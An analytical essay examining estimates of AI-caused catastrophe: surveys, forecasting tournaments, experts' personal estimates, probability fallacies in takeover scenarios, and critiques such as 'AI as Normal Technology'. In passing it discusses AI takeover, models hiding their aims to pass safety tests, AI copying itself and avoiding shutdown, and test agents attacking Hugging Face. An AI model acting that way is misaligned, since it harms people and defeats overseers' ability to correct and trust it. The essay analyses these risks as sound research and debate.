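AI Impacts contacted 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Critics often suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the very similar 2023 survey gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation did not mention risk, the group paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. The most important gap may be researchers at leading AI companies, who are probably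 underrepresented because those companies now publish less at these venues.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much estimates can depend on the audience and wording. People attending an event on AI risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend, and their question asked about "unimpeded" progress and offered ranges instead of a blank space. The survey also took place more than two years later, and it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

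Wording has a large effect on forecasts, even within the same survey. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2098, although the two questions sound almost equivalent. AI Impacts tests several wordings for this reason and describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

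Language models give much more similar answers than people do. When researchers asked 241 models the extinction question, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This similarity adds almost no evidence, because the models were probably trained on the same published surveys.

The surveys show that some people who work in AI take existential risk seriously, but they don't establish what researchers want done about it. In the December 2024 survey, 34% preferred faster global development, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the newer survey asked about frontier AI, while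 the earlier one asked about AI in general.

### Why forecasters and worried experts disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and economic changes. Participants made estimates, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

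| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 12% | 2.1% |

Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction, but that is the AI experts' figure, about eight times the superforecasters'. They also note that tournament estimates of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from only 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, which may explain most of the difference from the Delphi study.

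The institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other.

They also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Each side had already allowed for most of what it expected to see by 2030.

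The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm might come and whether it would amount to an existential catastrophe. The sceptics expected slower change and more time for people to respond.

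Forecasters' record on AI progress is a reason to question that expectation. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a newer example. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours. Experts expected that task length to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected had happened in under three weeks, though this single measurement doesn't prove the forecasts wrong.

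AI researchers have also repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By December 2024 they had moved that date to 2042.

How much this should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on the reasoning behind the estimate. A forecaster might think there is a 10% chance of sufficiently powerful AI this century and a 4% chance that such AI would cause extinction, which gives a total of 0.4%. If faster progress raises the first figure to 80%, the total rises to 3.2%, close to the experts' median in the tournament. But a sceptic who already expected powerful AI, and who trusts people to control it, would have little reason to change their answer. As with *AI 2027*, accurate predictions of test scores would not help much in judging whether people would keep control.

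Nobody can check these estimates against past outcomes. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 different days, we can check whether it rained on about ten of them. There are no past AI extinctions to count, so a person could estimate 0.1% or 20% for decades without past outcomes showing that either was wrong.

### Personal estimates

People in the AI industry often call their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios reports estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Amodei. LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates don't all refer to the same outcome, since Amodei's is for "a catastrophic outcome", which need not be extinction.

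The period an estimate covers matters as much as the outcome it describes. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). He has also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess".

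Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that Hubinger was not giving Anthropic's official view and considered the risk from current models low. He was concerned that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

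Some insiders give higher figures. In interviews published by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample. The interviews are evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but they don't measure how common that worry is among their colleagues.

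Christiano's estimates attracted the most attention in late 2026. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A constant risk of 4% a year would total about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the yearly risk rises after the first year.

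On 9 November, in a lecture in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the transcript published by Christiano and Wiblin, he said he had no quantitative model or comparable past events to rely on, and that any number would express "someone's subjective opinion". He put the chance at something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He did not expect them to do that, so he hoped the real probability was much lower, but he still considered the risk exceptionally high.

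Wiblin's introduction describes the risk as perhaps as high as 50% without "significant additional precautions". That condition is broader than Christiano's, because a company could take few new precautions without building AI in the fastest possible way. Christiano's estimate was also for takeover, not extinction. By takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he also considered that people might survive it.

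Christiano did not give a new overall figure in the lecture, so it's unclear whether "high risk" meant more than the 15% he had given in September. He had become more worried about the pace of progress. In his second lecture, he said that within two months he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds, although he had little confidence in the data.

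Hinton, who had introduced the lectures, then summarised them as saying that a takeover could happen in the next 18 months, and planned to tell a group of government leaders this. Christiano had said there was meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, but also that much of the risk lay further in the future. Leaders who heard only Hinton's summary would not learn this second point or the condition attached to the coin flip.

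## Do specific stories inform or mislead?

A detailed story makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, which can make it seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. They asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in a given year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. A flood caused by a California earthquake is one of many possible floods, so it cannot be more likely than a flood from any cause. But the typical estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake flood and 2.2% for any flood. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

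### Long stories and long lists

Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing may not notice that the whole story is unlikely.

But people can take the danger seriously without thinking any particular story is likely. If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

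Both results change when the steps or routes share a cause. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be weak or strong, and each of the ten steps has a 98% chance if they are weak and a 62% chance if they are strong. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to 41%. For the routes, suppose AI systems have a 10% chance of developing harmful aims, and each route has a 20% chance if they do and no chance if they don't. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 9%.

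| | Independent | Shared cause, as above | All happen together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps, 80% each | 11% | 41% | 80% |
| At least one of ten routes, 2% each | 18% | 9% | 2% |

In these examples, a shared cause makes a long story more likely, but it also makes a long list of stories less worrying. A race between AI companies could have both effects, because it would weaken many safeguards at once but would also be a single problem to fix.

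Long lists can mislead people too. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the chance that a death had natural causes at 58%. When others estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Someone who gave each of the 95 scenarios in the AIxrisks review a 1% chance, and treated them as independent, would get a 62% chance of catastrophe. Most of that 62% could come from reluctance to give any scenario less than 1%.

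### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has argued that splitting an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, and a 50% chance of surviving each gives 1.6% overall.

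Yudkowsky blames several habits. People estimate the probability of a late stage without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened, although a candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than he looked at the start. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, and they forget that the same outcome can happen even if a stage is skipped. Silver's forecast is weak evidence for this, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

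Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI is a better test. He considered the period up to 2070 and estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- People can build AI agents that plan and have advanced abilities: 65%
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%
- Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use: 40%
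- Some misaligned agents seek power and do great damage: 65%
- This grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened, so multiplying the figures doesn't assume that the steps are independent. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the figures. Raising the first five by ten percentage points and the last to 100% gives 12.7%, and Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

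The way an author divides the steps can also change the total. If Carlsmith had split his fifth step in two, each half would have needed a probability of about 63% to leave the total unchanged. An unsure author who wrote 50% for both would get a total of about 3%, without learning anything new about AI. Anyone making an estimate this way should therefore try merging and splitting the steps. The multiple-stage charge is a good reason to do this, but it does not show that the true probability is high.

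### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt the worldview behind most takeover stories. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption will be slow because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, a language model is the method and a code editor that uses it is the product. Individuals adopt the product first, to make simple apps. Organisations then have to adapt, which usually takes longest. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

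Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to demand proof of reliability before they trust AI with anything dangerous. A self-driving car company has to build a safety record, and regulators can take its cars off the road, as California did with Cruise in 2023. On this view, nobody would give the paper clip machine control of factories, because an AI that ignored common sense would fail at much smaller jobs first.

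For the dangers that remain, they prefer strengthening the things an attacker would target (resilience) to stopping dangerous AI from being built or spreading (prevention). For instance, a language model can't easily distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

Critics have several replies:

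- Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that people were already using chatbots for serious work, including medicine, without waiting for their institutions to approve.
- A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems that could replace people in much of what they do within a few decades.
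- The essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe.

The last reply seems the strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that they are stating a worldview, not defending a proposition, and that they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. Many of the takeover stories fail if they are right about superintelligence, but the history of electric motors is a much less useful guide if they are wrong.

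### The same year, read in two ways

By May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the argument. He agreed that growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But he thought AI's risks were abnormal because new and dangerous abilities surprise even its developers. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" measures, such as stopping companies from releasing a model.

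Replying in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They still favour resilience, because controlling the spread of AI would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons. Rivals can match the best AI systems within months, whereas bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

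Narayanan defended the framework again in a talk on 9 July 2026. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it is correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. AI systems that rapidly improve their successors could cause one, but he was "not losing sleep" over that. According to the title of an August essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's reading list, *At a glance*, agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The essay drew on only two case studies, so it supports his confidence only modestly.

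The day after the talk, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. The attack fits one part of the framework fairly well, since Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, cut off access and limited the damage. But it exposes a gap in the argument about reliability, because the agents did their harm while OpenAI was testing them, before any customer could have demanded proof that they were safe. Customers also don't always demand proof. Australia adopted Robodebt after its own comparison had shown that the method was usually wrong, and armed forces have used language models in wartime while the models' reliability was still in dispute.

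*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that another year of evidence has strengthened the case against Narayanan and Kapoor, and suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it is not evidence that the essay is wrong. The year's economic figures and security incidents support different parts of the argument, so the evidence does not entirely favor either side.

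### Could anything prove the stories wrong?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers, which they searched for in September 2024. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, and that readers can judge only how plausible they are.

Many of the papers define dangerous AI by qualities such as consciousness or free will, without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Many also predict the future with precise numbers. One paper puts the risk from misaligned AI as low as about 0.05% if developers build on language models, while another argues that humanity will permanently lose power by 2100. Almost none discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. Based on these findings, Bareis and colleagues suggest questions for readers, such as whether an author assumes that AI's abilities will grow exponentially and whether the author gains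 from the attention.

These are good questions, but some work outside the sample would do better on them. *AI 2027*, published after the search, describes computing power and rivalry with China at length. RAND's study of extinction also examined physical obstacles in detail.

The objection that these stories can't be refuted is strongest against vague ones. No number of safe years would refute "AI will eventually destroy us." A story with dates and mechanisms is less likely to come true in full, for the reasons Tversky and Kahneman gave, but more of it can be shown to be wrong. The *AI 2027* team could grade its forecasts for 2025 because they were specific.

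A harder case is the AI that hides its aims, since believers can explain good behaviour as concealment. Probability theory limits this move. Suppose someone puts the chance of a dangerous hidden aim at 10%, and expects a test to find deception 60% of the time if the aim exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The estimate should then change as follows:

- Deception found: 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 25%
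- No deception found: 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72) ≈ 5%

Someone who would raise their estimate of the risk when an AI fails a safety test must lower it when the AI passes. If the AI would pass whether or not it was safe, passing is not evidence for either side. The same standard applies to sceptics, whose claim that "people will adapt in time" is just as hard to refute unless they say what failure to adapt would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, which many people on both sides have not done.

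### Whose interests do the stories serve?

AI companies' warnings about their own products have drawn suspicion. Bareis and colleagues argue that the companies promote stories of all-powerful AI to raise their value and keep the attention of politicians and journalists. The Los Angeles Times reported that some people think the companies' worst-case scenarios have more to do with making their work seem important than with reality.

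A person's motives for telling a story don't determine whether it is true. Many of the people telling these stories also have little to gain from the companies' success. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI prepared to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticise it. Wiener and Bostrom were writing long before there was an AI industry of this kind to promote.

The companies' interests are also mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made developers liable for some disasters. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, helped draft it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A company may like the prestige of building something dangerous but not want the rules that follow. It might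 also welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

The suspicion matters most when readers have only a company's word to rely on. A laboratory's forecast that its next model will be dangerous deserves less trust than a transcript that outside investigators have read. But companies also have a motive to play down danger, so reassuring claims need independent checks too.

### Do the stories distract from present harm?

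Bareis and colleagues argue that attention and money devoted to one imagined future are not available for other problems. They call many of the scenarios "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. Their examples of neglected problems include the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about different risks.

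Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that one worry simply pushes out another in people's minds. It doesn't show what happens over years of coverage, or how legislators and funders behave. A committee with time for only one bill has to choose between concerns that a reader can hold together. Tracking budgets and parliamentary time, which Hoes and Gilardi did not do, would be a better test of the political claim.

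A poll from September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, also found both kinds of worry. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), 64% of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Critics have accused the polling firm, Blue Rose Research, of asking leading questions about AI, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

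Some remedies address both present and future harms. An auditor who can inspect a government's automated decisions would help benefit claimants now and make a later loss of control less likely. Other remedies compete, since money for research into deceptive superintelligence does not help someone whom a welfare system has wrongly accused of fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic safety laws, but as a review in Jotwell points out, their argument does not extend to laws against present harms, so it leaves room for laws that would help such a person.

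### Stories about what would have to go right

Critics can always call a story of destruction speculative, so Cappelen and colleagues ask them to put a probability on each of four survival stories: scientific barriers, a ban, safe goals and oversight. In their model, the stories are layers of protection. Disaster requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming that the earlier layers have failed.

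| View | Barriers hold | Ban holds | Goals are safe | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts safe goals most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues use "destroyed" to mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count an AI takeover of political control that leaves people free in their private lives. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a lower figure requires great confidence in at least some of the layers. Someone who gives the first two layers together an 80% chance of holding would still need at least 75% confidence in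 the last two together to put the risk at 5% or lower.

A weakness of the arithmetic is that the result depends on how many layers an author thinks of. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for additional survival stories but leave others to work them out. They also mistakenly give a range of 24% to 81% for the risk estimated by a pessimist who assigns each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success. The correct range is 32% to 81%.

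Their time frame, a few thousand years, makes oversight look especially weak. If the risk of disaster is a constant one in 1,000 each year, the chance of disaster over 3,000 years is 95%. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the total risk never reaches 10%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so steadily, because new abilities will sometimes get ahead of the safeguards. The long-run forecast therefore depends on how large and frequent those lapses are, which nobody knows.

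The scheme still helps show where people disagree. Franzen, for example, believes that any AI able to destroy humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other powerful AI systems to defend themselves. His confidence depends on the third and fourth layers. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will reject his reason for trusting the third layer, and can then ask how much he would still trust the fourth.

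Different survival stories also call for different policies. If a ban is the best hope, a serious accident could save humanity by persuading governments to act. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use accidents this way, and say that people who take this idea seriously may prefer making companies liable after an accident to licensing models beforehand. This strategy is risky because it accepts real harm in exchange for a political response that may never come. The incidents of 2026 led to calls for a slower pace but no ban.

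### Putting a price on an imagined disaster

Insurers already use invented stories to think about events that have never happened. In 2024 an American government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive bomb in Atlanta, and gave them the place, time and wind direction. Insurers needed these details to calculate their losses, but nobody had to believe that this particular attack was likely.

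Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, want to do the same for AI. They start from the premise that analysts can't give a probability to a disaster they haven't thought of. They divide possible disasters into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. An analyst who relies only on past events leaves out the first two groups.

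They propose a cycle with separate jobs. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophe, insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process, which gradually moves disasters from the unimagined group to the imagined one. In the simplest version of their model, the total loss up to time *t* is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

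Here N(t) is the number of disasters by time t, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. If a certain kind of cyberattack happened once every 50 years on average and cost US$400 billion each time, the expected loss would be US$8 billion a year. An estimate based only on history would be zero until the first attack.

Carpenter and colleagues see value in keeping the storytellers and the underwriters independent. This is a sensible protection against the conjunction fallacy, because a person who has spent weeks making a story convincing is badly placed to judge its probability. They also recommend stories rich in causes and possible countermeasures, which give the underwriters something to test. They expect the method to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, since the underwriters would have to estimate how likely a frightening story is.

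The underwriters would still have very little evidence to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy and present speculation as measurement, and hiring an insurer does not solve that problem. The simple model also assumes that disasters happen independently and at a steady rate, but one AI disaster might lead governments to prevent the next or leave them too weak to do so. Two stories about the same kind of attack could overlap, and adding their losses would count some of the damage twice.

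The method works best for large but survivable disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down payments in several countries. Underwriters can estimate the cost of a week without payments, and a government can compare that with the price of a backup system. Human extinction has no comparable price, and insurance could not pay out after it.
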